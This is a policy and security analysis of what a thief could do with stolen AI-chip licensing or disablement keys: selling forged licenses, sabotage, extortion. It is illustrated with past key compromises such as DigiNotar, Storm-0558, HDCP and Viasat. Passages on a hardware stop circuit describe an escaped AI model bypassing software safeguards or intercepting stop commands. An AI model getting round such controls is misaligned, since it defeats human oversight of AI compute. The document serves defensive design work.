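$$10{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (100 \times 86{,}400) \approx 3.5 \times 10^{25}$$

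operations.

That is close to the $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ that Meta reported for the largest of its Llama 3.1 models, released in July 2024. It is about a fourteenth of the $5 \times 10^{26}$ that Epoch AI has estimated for xAI's Grok 4, released a year later. O'Gara and colleagues note that a former US executive order required developers to report models above $10^{26}$ operations, a threshold this total would not have reached. The thief's chips would need about 290 days to reach it and about four years to match Grok 4. Developers of newer models seldom publish their totals, but they have probably used more.

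So 10,000 chips would not be enough for the thief to train a frontier model. With 100,000, closer to the clusters that leading developers use, the same 100 days would yield $3.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, most of the compute used to train Grok 4. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) points out that developers need less hardware to reach any given dangerous capability as chips and algorithms improve. The thief could also skip training and use the chips to run a model that somebody else has built.

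The thief's work during this run would depend on the license design. Petrie's example license lasts just under six days, so each chip would need 18 of them for the 100 days. The thief could sign all 180,000 licenses in an afternoon and would not need the key again during the run. The off-switch design would require about 2 billion licenses, which the thief could sign only during the run. This would be a nuisance for a thief who owns the data center but would add little risk, because the signing computer can sit in the same building as the chips.

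A stolen key would be worth most during a general halt. Petrie suggests that regulators might delay licenses for everyone if they found very dangerous capabilities in a new AI system. Someone with a stolen key could keep training while law-abiding competitors waited, and the resulting lead could be worth more than the computing itself. This would also defeat the purpose of the halt, because the only developer still training would be one willing to break the rules.

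### Selling licenses and unlocked chips

A thief without a data center can sell licenses to people who hold locked chips, or buy locked chips cheaply and resell them as license-free. Current prices suggest what buyers might pay. CNAS describes an order for 2,400 H100s in servers worth $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. Apparently in the same case, the smuggler installed the chips in a Malaysian data center to fool inspectors, then sent them to China. In another case, prosecutors say a California dealer, Greg Lui, ordered 27 H100 servers from an American manufacturer for about $7.6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). That is about $35,000 per chip if each server held the usual eight.

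In a statement carried by NDTV Profit, Nvidia called smuggling a losing proposition "legally, economically and technically". It may be right about the law, but buyers have evidently been willing to pay a good deal extra for working chips without support. A chip that stopped working within a week would sell for much less, so most of the $50,000 would depend on the licenses, and whoever could supply them could claim a large share of it.

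In the firmware design, the thief can make that sale once and disappear. The thief could sell a single license large enough to last the chip's working life. Five years at 2 billion cycles a second comes to about $3.2 \times 10^{17}$ cycles, or 316 times Petrie's example. However, the firmware might reject such a large allowance as unreasonable, and in the basic version of the design, the buyer would lose whatever remained of the license the first time the chip powered off.

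A careful seller would therefore supply a bundle of smaller licenses, with spares for restarts. Secure memory limits how many a chip can use, and Petrie warns that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for recording used licenses. If a chip had room to record 100, each license would have to last at least 18 days to cover five years. The buyer could check every signature before paying, because that takes only the public key. The chip would still check each license and halt without one, but the buyer would hardly notice the difference from a license-free chip.

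Selling licenses to people who already have chips would be nearly as simple. The customer would read out the chips' device IDs and send them to the thief, who would send back the license files. Petrie suggests that honest owners could request licenses by email or through a web portal, and a thief could take orders the same way.

The off-switch design rules out both one-time sales. Each circuit's allowance is zero when the chip powers on, and nobody can sign a license for a nonce that doesn't exist yet. A chip advertised as license-free would stop working soon after it left the seller, so the thief could offer only a subscription. This would bring regular income and give the thief a hold over the customers, whose chips would halt if they stopped paying. But the thief would have to stay in business for years and avoid long interruptions in service.

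A continuing service is also easier to find. The same data centers would have to contact it every day, and this regular contact could give it away even though the traffic would be small. Supplying 10,000 chips would take 20 million licenses a day, or about 1.6 gigabytes at 16 bytes for each nonce and 64 for each signature. One informer among the customers could also lead investigators to the service, and after a raid the customers' chips would stop within hours or days. If the thief had sold prepaid bundles of licenses instead, a raid would not stop the chips they were sold for.

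The thief could avoid the daily traffic by giving each customer a hardware security module that contains the key and signs licenses on the spot. But each module gives someone else another copy of the key, and a government customer might be able to open the module. A government might also insist on buying the key outright. That would be the thief's simplest sale, but the buyer could then supply licenses to other people and leave the thief with no business.

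### Why the thief needs secrecy

A thief can use a stolen licensing key for years without anyone noticing. A forged license leaves no record at the signing service, and a chip that stays offline never reports having used it. Honest owners keep getting genuine licenses and see nothing unusual. Petrie wants regulators to demand proof of past use, which would expose a license number that nobody had issued, but the holder of a diverted chip would not send that proof. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia can estimate a GPU's location from how long its messages take to travel to the company's servers and back, but this also requires the chip to be online.

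Selling is more likely to expose the theft than private use is. An investigator could buy one supposedly license-free chip, find that it ran on licenses the regulator had never issued, and conclude that somebody had the key. A thief who sought many customers by advertising as openly as the sellers in CNAS's search would also be easy to find.

The key would remain useful for a while after the theft was discovered. In the firmware design, honest owners would install an update with a new public key, but the holders of diverted chips would keep the old firmware, which would still accept the thief's licenses. In the off-switch design, no update could change the public key in chips already made. In both designs, the chipmaker could put a new public key in every new chip. The thief would then keep the chips already running on forged licenses but lose access to new ones, and those older chips would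 lose value every year.

The government's reaction could hurt the thief even more. While the theft stays secret, the government may keep approving sales to countries that smugglers route chips through, because it believes any diverted chip will soon stop working. Those sales would keep the smugglers supplied. If the government learned of the theft, it could block the exports and send inspectors to look for chips it had trusted the licenses to control.

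The most damaging holder of a stolen licensing key may be a government that never sells a license. It could divert chips steadily through front companies and run them in its own data centers, with no customers who could report it. A criminal who sells licenses has less reason to wait, because another thief with a copy of the key or a customer's arrest could end the business at any time. The criminal would do best to sell as many licenses as possible before the rightful holder found out.

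## What does a thief gain from a disablement key?

A disablement key does not help anyone run chips, so the people who would buy forged licenses have no reason to want it. It is useful only to someone who gains from stopping other people's chips or expects the owners to pay to keep them running.

### How a chip checks a stop command

Forzani's thesis shows how such a command could work, although its purpose is to stop an AI system that has escaped its operators' control rather than to catch smugglers. Software safeguards run alongside the AI model they restrain, so a capable enough model might find a way around them. Forzani instead puts a small circuit on the GPU, designed so that software cannot bypass it. A trusted monitor outside the chip decides when to stop the chip and sends it a 64-byte message.

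The circuit monitors data on its way to the GPU's memory, at a point hidden from both the operating system and the running model. When a command appears, the circuit checks it with ChaCha20-Poly1305, a widely used encryption scheme that attaches a short code, called a tag, to each message. The sender calculates the tag from the message and a secret key shared with the chip, and the chip repeats the calculation. If the tags match, the sender must have had the key. A standard tag is 16 bytes long, which allows about $3 \times 10^{38}$ values. At 1,376 clock cycles per check and 2 billion cycles per second, the circuit could test about 1.5 million guesses a second, so guessing a tag would take far longer than the universe has existed.

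The circuit also keeps a replay counter, which lets it reject any message it has already acted on. Without the counter, someone who recorded a genuine stop command during a drill could send it again later. The counter does not stop a thief who has the key, because the thief can make new messages.

Forzani wrote the circuit in code that engineers can turn into a chip layout and tested it in two small GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The circuit accepted genuine messages, rejected repeated ones, and switched the GPU off and on as intended. The tests used designs rather than a manufactured chip, but they suggest that cost would not be an obstacle, because the circuit would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area.

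### How many chips one theft exposes

A thief who bought a chip and extracted its secret key would gain only the power to stop that chip, as long as each chip had its own key. If the whole fleet shared one key, extracting it from a single chip would expose them all. Petrie recommends unique keys wherever chips have to store secret keys.

Unique secrets don't help if the theft happens at the other end. The rightful holder needs either a list of every chip's secret or a master key $K$ from which to calculate them:

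$$k_i = F(K, i),$$

where $i$ is the chip's ID and $F$ is a function that nobody can practically run backwards. Extracting $k_i$ from one chip reveals nothing about $K$, but a thief who steals $K$ can calculate every secret in the fleet. The thief would then have to make a separate command for each chip, which is hardly a burden. For 100,000 chips, the commands would come to 6.4 megabytes.

If the chips used digital signatures, they would hold no secret for a thief to extract, but a stolen private key would still work on the whole fleet unless the rightful holder used different keys for different batches, as Petrie suggests for licensing. With 20 equal batches, a thief with one key could disable 5% of the chips. The holder would have to store the 20 keys separately, because a thief who found them all in one place could disable the whole fleet. O'Gara and colleagues similarly suggest varying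 chip designs, so that an attacker who found a hardware flaw in one design could exploit it on only a fraction of the chips.

### Getting the command to the chip

Petrie rejected stop commands because they may never reach a hidden, disconnected chip, and a thief with a disablement key would face the same problem. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) similarly note in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that authorities must know where chips are before they can inspect them or shut them down. A smuggler who hides chips from the government therefore also hides them from a thief, but honest owners seldom hide theirs.

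An invented example shows how lopsided the result could be. Suppose a fleet includes a million lawful chips, 90% of which a command can reach, and 100,000 diverted chips, 5% of which it can reach. A thief who sent the command everywhere would stop

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.9 = 900{,}000$$

lawful chips and only 5,000 diverted ones. If the government used the same key against smugglers, it would miss 95,000 of the 100,000 chips it was after. So a disablement key is a poor tool for export control, which is the main reason governments would want one, and a good tool for somebody who wants to attack lawful data centers.

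Better tracking would help a thief as well as the government. Barnett and colleagues list measures like following chip shipments and moving AI chips into a small number of registered data centers. A thief who obtained the register as well as the key would have a list of targets. Most smuggled chips would be missing from the register unless the tracking had found them.

Designers could also try to make commands harder to block. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, expect that an AI model or a hostile person might try to intercept a command sent from outside. In the thesis, Forzani tried disguising the command as ordinary sentences. The GPU had to run a language model to recover the 64 bytes from them. In principle, this could reach a chip that has no management connection but does process text from outside. However, a statistical test of how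 natural the sentences were could pick them out, and the decoding program left a recognizable pattern of activity on the GPU.

Even perfectly disguised disablement commands would probably do little against smugglers, who could refuse to run the program that decodes them. A lawful owner might have to run it. If a thief then stole the key, the owner would have trouble filtering out the thief's commands, because the delivery method was designed to defeat filtering. The owner could still disconnect the chips from the internet. That might be tolerable for a training run that uses stored data, but a company that serves customers online would have to stop serving them.

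### Sabotage

A saboteur wants the chips to stop and doesn't need anything from the victim. A rival company might want to delay a competitor's training run, and a hostile government might want to shut down data centers at the start of a war. Either could use a copied key without modifying it. How long the damage lasts depends on what the stop command does to the chip.

Engineers have already proposed ways to disable a chip permanently. O'Gara and colleagues describe "zeroization", in which a chip that detects tampering could delete the key it needs to start up. Ansari describes a proposal in which the chip would blow microscopic fuses. In both cases, the chip's own sensors would trigger the response to a physical break-in. If a designer also let a remote command trigger it, a thief with the disablement key could destroy a data center's chips from another country, and the rightful holder could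 not undo the damage. A government might want to destroy diverted chips this way, but the command is least likely to reach those chips. A reversible stop would work just as well for an emergency halt.

If the rightful holder can send a restart command, the outage lasts only until staff notice it, work out the cause and send the command. A saboteur could still do serious harm by stopping only a few of a data center's chips. Chips in a large training run typically work in step and wait for each other's results, so stopping a few could halt the whole run and wipe out all the work since the last saved copy.

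A command that slows chips down would do less damage but might go unnoticed for longer. Ma and Forzani, working with two Princeton colleagues, simulated an Nvidia A100 GPU and restricted parts of its memory system while it ran the main calculations in a language model. Cutting the chip's shared cache to one-eighth of its size reduced the model's speed by 80% when processing a prompt, but by only 3% when writing its answer. The new speed settled within about 80,000 clock cycles, or roughly 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed (the paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently by mistake). An owner would notice an 80% loss at once, but a milder setting might leave the owner searching for a software fault for weeks.

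### Extortion

Extorting money to restart a victim's chips is harder than stopping them. The stop has to be reversible, or the thief has nothing to sell. The thief also has to be the only one who can restart the chips, or be able to stop them again whenever someone else restarts them. The victim has to believe that the thief has the key, and must be unable to replace the key quickly, since otherwise the victim has little reason to pay.

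A copied key meets these conditions only in part. If the rightful holder can still sign a restart, nobody needs to buy one from the thief. The thief can sell only a promise not to stop the chips again, which may be worth something for a while. If a training job takes 20 minutes to reload after each stop and the thief stops the chips every 15 minutes, the owner gets no useful work done, however promptly the rightful holder restarts them. A replay counter doesn't end this cycle, because both the thief and the rightful holder can sign new messages.

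The contest ends when the rightful holder replaces the key or the owner blocks the commands. That puts a limit on what a victim should pay:

$$P_{\max} = c \times T \times f,$$

where $c$ is the loss from one day with every chip down, $T$ is the number of days needed to replace the key, and $f$ is the share of the work that the owner can't safely move to disconnected chips. If replacing the key takes ten days and half the work can continue offline, the limit is five days' losses. A cautious victim would offer less, because the thief keeps a copy of the key after being paid and may come back. In ordinary ransomware, criminals encrypt a victim's files and sell the means of decrypting them, so a victim who pays and gets a working decryption key has the files back for good. Here the rightful holder would have to replace the key even after a payment, which means the money buys only time.

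What the thief can offer for sale depends on who else can restart the chips:

| Situation | Who can restart the chips | What the thief can sell |
|---|---|---|
| Copied key that also signs restarts | The thief and the rightful holder | A promise not to stop them again |
| Copied key, with a separate key for restarts | The rightful holder | A promise not to stop them again |
| Seized key that also signs restarts | The thief | A restart |
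| Permanent stop | Nobody | A promise to spare chips that still run |

The last row is an exception to the rule that the stop must be reversible. A thief could destroy a few chips and threaten to destroy the rest. A permanent stop command is therefore dangerous even if nobody ever uses it on a whole fleet.

A thief who has seized the key comes closer to holding the chips hostage, because they stay off until the thief relents or somebody finds another way to give them a new key.

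A thief can easily prove they have the key if the chips use digital signatures, because the thief can sign a harmless message and anyone with the public key can check the signature. If the chips use a shared secret, as in Forzani's design, a victim who doesn't know the secret can't check an authentication tag made with it. The thief would have to convince the rightful holder, who does know the secret, or demonstrate the key on a working chip.

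The victim's best defense is to change the key quickly, but some features that make a stop command effective also make the key harder to change. As with a licensing key, an update can't replace a public key that the designer wired into the hardware. Forzani's circuit has no software interface through which a rogue model could bypass it, but that means the owner can't change the key through software either. The designer would need to provide some other protected way to install a new key. That method shouldn't rely on the disablement key for authentication, because a thief with a copy could then change the key first and lock out the rightful holder.

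The owner of the chips usually can't take any of these steps alone, because only the chipmaker or government that holds the key can sign a restart or approve a new key. An owner facing a ransom demand therefore has to wait for somebody else to act. The thief might prefer to threaten the chipmaker directly, since it would worry about every customer's losses and its own reputation, and might pay to keep the theft quiet.

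### Keeping the key in reserve

Using a stolen disablement key usually reveals the theft. If thousands of chips stop at once and the signing service has no record of a command to stop them, its staff will soon suspect a theft. The thief may get only one large attack before the rightful holder starts replacing keys, whereas someone who steals a licensing key can run chips in secret for years.

Small attacks could be harder to recognize. While training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 GPUs, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Engineers might not suspect an attack if a few more occurred. If the chips logged every stop command they accepted, staff could usually tell a command from a breakdown.

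Because a large attack reveals the theft, a thief might save the key for a crisis. A government could copy it in peacetime and use it years later, when stopping a rival's data centers for even a day would matter most. Until then, the thief can check a stolen signing key against the public key without sending anything to the victim's chips. The main risk of waiting is that the rightful holder may replace the key during routine maintenance, making the copy useless without knowing it had been stolen.

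A stolen disablement key is less useful for deterrence than a missile, which still works when the other side knows about it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter each other from building destabilizing AI systems by threatening to sabotage them, an arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A thief could make such a threat with a stolen key instead of attacking, but deterrence works only if the other side knows about the threat, and a government that hears its key has been stolen can replace the key or disconnect its chips.

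If the key were wired into the chips, their owners would have to isolate them, replace them or live with the risk, and a government with the key could keep making threats for as long as the chips stayed in service. With a replaceable key, the same government would do better to say nothing and keep the option of a surprise attack.

### Limiting the key or leaving it out

Reber's objection to kill switches is strongest against a disablement key that covers a whole fleet. Reber contrasts a built-in switch with "defense in depth", which gives a system several layers of protection so that no single flaw can shut it down. Nvidia has commercial reasons to make this argument, but Ma and Forzani raise the same objection even though they want hardware controls on AI. They describe full-chip shutdown as a single point of failure that would also disrupt harmless work on the same chip. Petrie, who favors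 an off-switch, sets a security goal that nobody should be able to exploit the circuits to block lawful use. A licensing circuit can come close to that goal if its key can only add to a chip's allowance, but the goal is much harder to meet with a disablement key because its purpose is to block use.

Limiting what the command can do would reduce the damage from a stolen key. Ma and Forzani propose slowing AI work instead of shutting down the chip. In their simulations, memory restrictions slowed most of six non-AI programs much less than they slowed a language model, while switching off some of the GPU's cores slowed nearly everything. A thief who could only impose memory restrictions would badly hurt a chatbot company but might do little harm to a hospital scanner, although the researchers didn't test one. An 80% slowdown would still reduce 100,000 chips to the work of 20,000, and combining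 restrictions could reduce it further. One key could also still affect the whole fleet. Limiting how many chips a command can stop at once would also reduce the damage.

The authority to stop chips could also be split among several parties. According to Ansari, researchers have suggested requiring independent jurisdictions to agree, but nobody has worked out such a scheme in detail.

The simplest response is to leave out the stop command, which is possible if the government only wants to find diverted chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, makes this case for software that verifies a chip's location. It says the software could not disable a chip or change its performance, even if somebody moved the chip. The group also quotes Nvidia's own statement that software features under the user's control are not hardware backdoors. Its argument is stronger on that point, because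 Reber's objections to a kill switch don't apply to software that can't stop a chip.

Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reported that some technology policy experts thought even a location-tracking requirement could eventually lead to more intrusive controls. Their concern has some basis because draft legislation submitted to the House Rules Committee in July 2025 included a provision on developing secondary requirements, although these needn't include an off switch.

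Chips could also lock themselves without an outside command. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests chips that disable their own main functions when they detect tampering or movement across an unauthorized border. There would then be no disablement key to steal, and the lock could work on a hidden chip that a command would miss. But if the chip relied on signed messages from location servers to determine where it is, anyone who could forge or block those messages might be able to lock honest owners' chips.

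None of these alternatives fully replaces a stop command in an emergency, but the command may add less than it seems to. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI system that runs only in data centers. If the operator cooperates, officials can order the chips turned off, and if not, they may be able to cut the power. A disablement key would be faster, and it could matter a great deal if the data center were abroad or if an AI system had taken control of the building's computers. The key would probably fail on chips hidden in a smuggler's warehouse, where officials have no other way to act.

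## What happened when comparable keys and controls were compromised?

There are no licensing or disablement keys for AI chips to steal yet, so the nearest evidence comes from other technologies. Intruders have forged website certificates and login tokens, which are signed permissions much like licenses, and somebody published the master key of a copy-protection system for video. Attackers have also disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, somebody remotely locked looted farm machinery, and a faulty software update crashed millions of computers. None of these last three incidents is known to have involved a stolen disablement key, so they are better evidence about the effects of a sudden stop than about how a thief would get the key.

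### Forged website certificates

When a browser connects to a site such as Gmail, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that site. The signature comes from a certificate authority, a company whose public key the browser already trusts. Someone who gets a false certificate signed can run a fake Gmail that browsers treat as real, if they can also divert victims' traffic to it.

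DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for the Dutch government's online services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report by the security firm Fox-IT, reconstructs a break-in there. The intruder entered DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011 and reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July. The private keys were in a hardware security module in a guarded room, and the investigators did not show that anyone copied them. But the module signed requests from the issuing servers whenever staff had activated a key with a smartcard, and at least some keys were active. The intruder therefore misused the signing service and probably never had the keys.

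The intruder's first attempts to issue false certificates, on 2 July, failed. The intruder first succeeded on 10 July, and investigators eventually identified 531 false certificates. There may have been more, because the intruder controlled the servers that held DigiNotar's logs and had tampered with the logs.

DigiNotar's staff discovered the false certificates on 19 July, when they repaired a daily automated test and it showed certificates that did not match the company's records. They revoked the ones they could find, called in a security firm and believed by the end of the month that the trouble was over. According to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, DigiNotar did not immediately tell its customers or the authorities. The company had also missed a certificate that covered every Google address, whose serial number investigators later found only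 in a deleted file.

On 4 August somebody began using the Google certificate to intercept traffic on a large scale, almost all of it in Iran. The last trace of the intruder in DigiNotar's network dates from 24 July, so the intruder had apparently been gone for eleven days. The certificate was valid for two years, and the attacker needed nothing more from DigiNotar to use it. A license that an intruder got signed would likewise keep working after the intruder lost access.

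DigiNotar ran a server that browsers could use to check whether a certificate was still valid. The server followed the usual standard and returned "good" for any serial number it did not recognize. It did so for the forged Google certificate 654,313 times, to 298,140 internet addresses. Several people can share one address, so the number of victims is uncertain. The attacker could probably read the victims' email and use it to reset their passwords on other sites.

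The interception was discovered because Google's Chrome browser had an extra check for certificates on Google's own sites. A Gmail user with an Iranian internet provider saw Chrome's warning and posted about it on 28 August. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, and on 1 September it set the server to reject every serial number missing from its records. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in the company on 3 September, most browser makers did the same, and a court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

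Honest customers lost their certificates too. The intruder could have made forgeries that looked genuine, so nobody could be sure which certificates to trust. The rules required DigiNotar to revoke them all. The government certificates lasted until 28 September, but the Dutch tax administration accepted some risk and kept its own for longer, with added precautions. A licensing authority would face a similar choice after a break-in. If it canceled every license the intruder might have forged, honest owners would need new ones quickly or their chips would stop.

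DigiNotar's forgeries were easier to cancel than forged chip licenses would be. Browser makers could remove the company from their lists of trusted issuers with a software update that users wanted for their own protection, but holders of diverted chips would refuse such an update.

### Forged access to email

The theft of a Microsoft signing key is closer to the theft of a licensing key, because the thief could sign permissions without using Microsoft's computers. When someone logs in to a Microsoft email account, Microsoft's identity system issues a signed token, and the mail servers admit whoever presents it. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, describes how a group known as Storm-0558 made its own tokens with the stolen key. Microsoft and other investigators tie the group to the Chinese government.

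The hacking group Storm-0558 had a private key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. The key should not have worked on company and government email, but a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked login tokens allowed it to. Together, the key and the flaw gave the group access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The group broke into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

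The first known break-in was on 15 May 2023, but there may have been earlier ones, as Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days. The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June through an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that its security staff had written to detect unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on a detailed log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. When the department reported the problem the next day, Microsoft assumed that the intruder had stolen passwords or broken into users' devices. The company took ten days to realize that somebody was forging tokens.

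The thief may have had the key for much longer than a month. As of March 2024, Microsoft did not know how or when Storm-0558 got it. The company suspected a link to the group's intrusion into its corporate network between April and August 2021, but had no specific evidence. If that suspicion is right, the theft went unnoticed for nearly two years. Microsoft publicly named a likely route for the leak in September 2023, then found it had no evidence for that route, and did not correct the statement for six months.

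Microsoft canceled the key on 24 June 2023 and soon cleared stored data that could have let the forged tokens keep working. This seems to have worked, because the group almost immediately began sending phishing emails to try to get back into the same mailboxes. But Microsoft had replaced the key without learning how the thief took it, so it could not be sure the new one was safe from the same method.

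The key should also have been out of use already, because Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. But the company changed its consumer keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped changing them altogether after the process contributed to a major outage. If a mistake while changing keys could halt thousands of honest owners' chips, a licensing authority's staff might likewise keep putting off the change, and a thief's copy of the old key would keep working.

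The theft of a chip licensing key would differ from the Microsoft key theft in two main ways. Microsoft could cancel the stolen key in its own data centers, and every forged token had to pass through servers that kept logs, whereas a diverted chip can accept forged licenses without contacting anyone. Storm-0558 also used the stolen key to read other people's email, while a forged license only helps someone run chips they already hold.

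### A published master key

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), a system created by Intel, encrypts video sent from a disc player to a television and checks that both devices are licensed by the system's central authority. In September 2010 an unknown person posted the HDCP master key on a public website. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, a blog post by the computer scientist Ed Felten, explains that the authority uses this key to compute each device's private key from its public key, and that anyone else who has the master key can do the same.

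The master key is a square table of numbers, $M$. In simplified form, a player's public key is a row $a$ of zeros and ones, and its private key is $aM$. A television with a public key $b$, written as a column, has the private key $Mb$. The devices exchange public keys, and each combines the other's with its own private key to reach the same secret:

$$(aM)b = a(Mb).$$

A small example uses a table with 1 and 4 in the top row and 2 and 3 in the bottom row. If the player's public key is (1, 1), its private key is the sum of the rows, (3, 7). If the television's public key is (0, 1), its private key is the second column, (4, 3). The player uses the television's public key to pick out its own second number, 7. The television uses the player's public key to add its own two numbers, 4 and 3, and also gets 7. The real table has 40 rows and 40 columns of much larger numbers.

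This arithmetic has a serious weakness. Each private key consists of sums of numbers from the table, so someone who collects enough private keys can solve for the table. Researchers pointed this out in a 2001 paper, nine years before the leak. Intel's spokesman told CNET the company did not know who had posted the key or how they got it, according to CBS News' *Intel: Leaked Copy Protection Code is Genuine*. The poster may therefore have calculated the key from the private keys in ordinary devices rather than stolen it. A sound digital-signature scheme for licenses would not have this weakness, because a chip would hold only a public key.

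Nobody can tell how long the HDCP key was in private hands before it was published. It is also unclear what the poster gained, since giving the key away left nothing to sell. Publication let anyone else decrypt HDCP video or make devices that passed as licensed. Felten believed HDCP no longer provided security, but he expected little effect on consumers because he thought mainstream manufacturers would keep buying licenses. The most likely victims were film companies, whose releases became easier to copy.

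Intel confirmed that the key was genuine but predicted that HDCP would remain effective. Its spokesman argued that a pirate would have to build the technology into a chip, which would be difficult and costly, and that Intel could sue sellers under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law against bypassing copy protection. About two years later, Intel and Warner Bros. sued an American company, Freedom USA. Its products presumably relied on the leaked key, according to Tom's Hardware's *Warner Bros, Intel File DMCA Suit Over HDCP Crack Devices*.

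Later lawsuits over HDCP 2.2, a newer version with different cryptography, had mixed results. They show how well the law worked against devices that bypass copy protection in general, but they are weak evidence about the leaked key. The hardware seller Ace Deal agreed to pay $5.2 million and stop selling devices that removed the protection, according to Engadget's *4K copy protection removal shop settles for $5.2 million* (2016). Warner Bros. and Intel's subsidiary also settled with LegendSky, a Chinese company that claimed its devices only converted the protection to a weaker form, but TorrentFreak (2016) described the two plaintiffs as being on the losing end of that settlement.

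HDCP resembles chip licensing in that millions of devices already in people's homes relied on the leaked key, and their owners had little reason to replace them. Intel's main reassurance, that a video pirate would have to build a device, would not apply to AI chips, because someone with a licensing key only has to sign a file for a chip that already exists. The people with most reason to use the key might also be foreign governments, which would be much harder to sue than a shop in California.

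### Satellite modems disabled in under an hour

Of the cases here, the attack on Viasat, an American satellite company, is the closest known parallel to a thief sending stop commands. Viasat's KA-SAT satellite provides broadband in Europe and the Middle East. On 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of customers' modems. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that the attackers entered the part of the network used to manage it, then sent legitimate management commands to large numbers of modems at once. The commands overwrote data in the modems' memory, so the modems could not connect.

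At 03:02 UTC, Viasat's staff detected a flood of malicious traffic from modems in Ukraine that made it hard for other modems to stay online. Modems dropped offline gradually at first, then in large numbers across Europe over roughly 45 minutes starting at about 04:15. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* reports that the attackers had logged in through a management center in Turin at 5 p.m. local time the day before, about eleven hours before the flood.

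Viasat's accounts of the method differ. In March 2022 the company blamed a misconfigured VPN, a system for remote access, and said it had no evidence that the attackers had used its normal software-update process. At a conference in 2023, its head of information security said the attackers had reached a server that delivered software updates to the modems, and that Viasat still didn't know how they first got into the VPN. The first account is more like misuse of a disablement key and the second is closer to misuse of a firmware-signing key, although neither mentions a stolen key. In both accounts, the modems accepted the instructions because they came from a part of the network the modems trusted.

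The attack took 40,000 to 45,000 modems offline, and thousands never came back online. American and European officials believe that Russia wanted to disrupt communications within Ukraine's government and military, but many of the modems belonged to customers elsewhere. The German manufacturer Enercon said it could no longer monitor and control 5,800 wind turbines remotely, according to Euronews' *Satellite outage knocks out control of Enercon wind turbines* (2022). Together the turbines could generate 11 gigawatts.

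According to a statement published by Evwind, a wind-industry news site, the turbines switched to automatic mode and kept producing electricity. They ran by default when they lost contact with Enercon. If they had needed regular permission over the same link, the outage could have stopped them too.

Repairs took much longer than the attack. Viasat stabilized the network within days, and over-the-air updates restored some modems. A factory reset could restore the others, but the company found it quicker to replace them and had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by 30 March. Enercon had to visit its wind farms. Many of the farms had no backup connection, and Enercon replaced damaged hardware at some and switched others to mobile links, according to Modern Power Systems. By 19 April, 54 days after the attack, it had reconnected more than 95% of the affected turbines, according to Evwind's *Over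 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*.

The attackers also obstructed repairs by using thousands of modems to flood Viasat's systems so that customers could not reconnect. When the company blocked this, they targeted particular terminals to keep them offline. A thief who stopped chips after each restart would create a similar contest between attack and repair. Viasat eventually moved the service to new infrastructure, but it was still fending off attacks in 2023.

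An attacker could find AI chips harder to reach than Viasat's modems, because a satellite modem has to stay connected to be useful, while a chip working on stored data could stay offline for a while. But disabled chips would be harder to replace. Modems are cheap, and Viasat had replacements to send. At about $35,000 each, the price in the alleged Los Angeles smuggling order, 30,000 replacement AI chips would cost more than $1 billion, and that many might not be available.

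### Looted tractors and harvesters

In the spring of 2022, a remote lock reportedly worked against thieves. According to a CNN report republished by CTV News, Russian troops took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership in Russian-occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and moved some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya. When they tried to start the harvesters, which cost $300,000 each, they found that somebody had locked them remotely.

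The details come mainly from one contact in Melitopol, whom CNN did not name for safety reasons. The story has some support. The dealer, Agrotek, posted about the thefts on Facebook, and the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad commented that machines had been remotely locked, according to DW, the German broadcaster. But reports differ on who locked them. Farm Equipment (2022), a trade publication, credited the dealer, while Entrepreneur credited John Deere. CNN didn't identify who did it or establish how many of the 27 machines were locked.

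The command apparently came from the rightful owner's side, so the remote lock was used as intended and nobody had stolen a key. The case shows that stop commands can reach stolen goods. The machines reported their GPS positions from Chechnya, so at least some still had a working connection after the theft. The looters may not have known about the lock or may not have thought to disconnect the machines. Chip smugglers would be better prepared, since the controls would be public and avoiding them would be part of the business.

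Thieves can also take their time trying to bypass a lock. CNN's contact had heard that the looters had found consultants in Russia to help them do this. Whether they succeeded is unknown, so this case has no recovery time to compare with the others. The attempt was plausible, because some American farmers were already using pirated Ukrainian versions of John Deere's software to get around the company's repair restrictions. Even if the machines stayed locked, the looters could sell them for parts, while an AI chip that never ran again would be worth much less.

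### A faulty update

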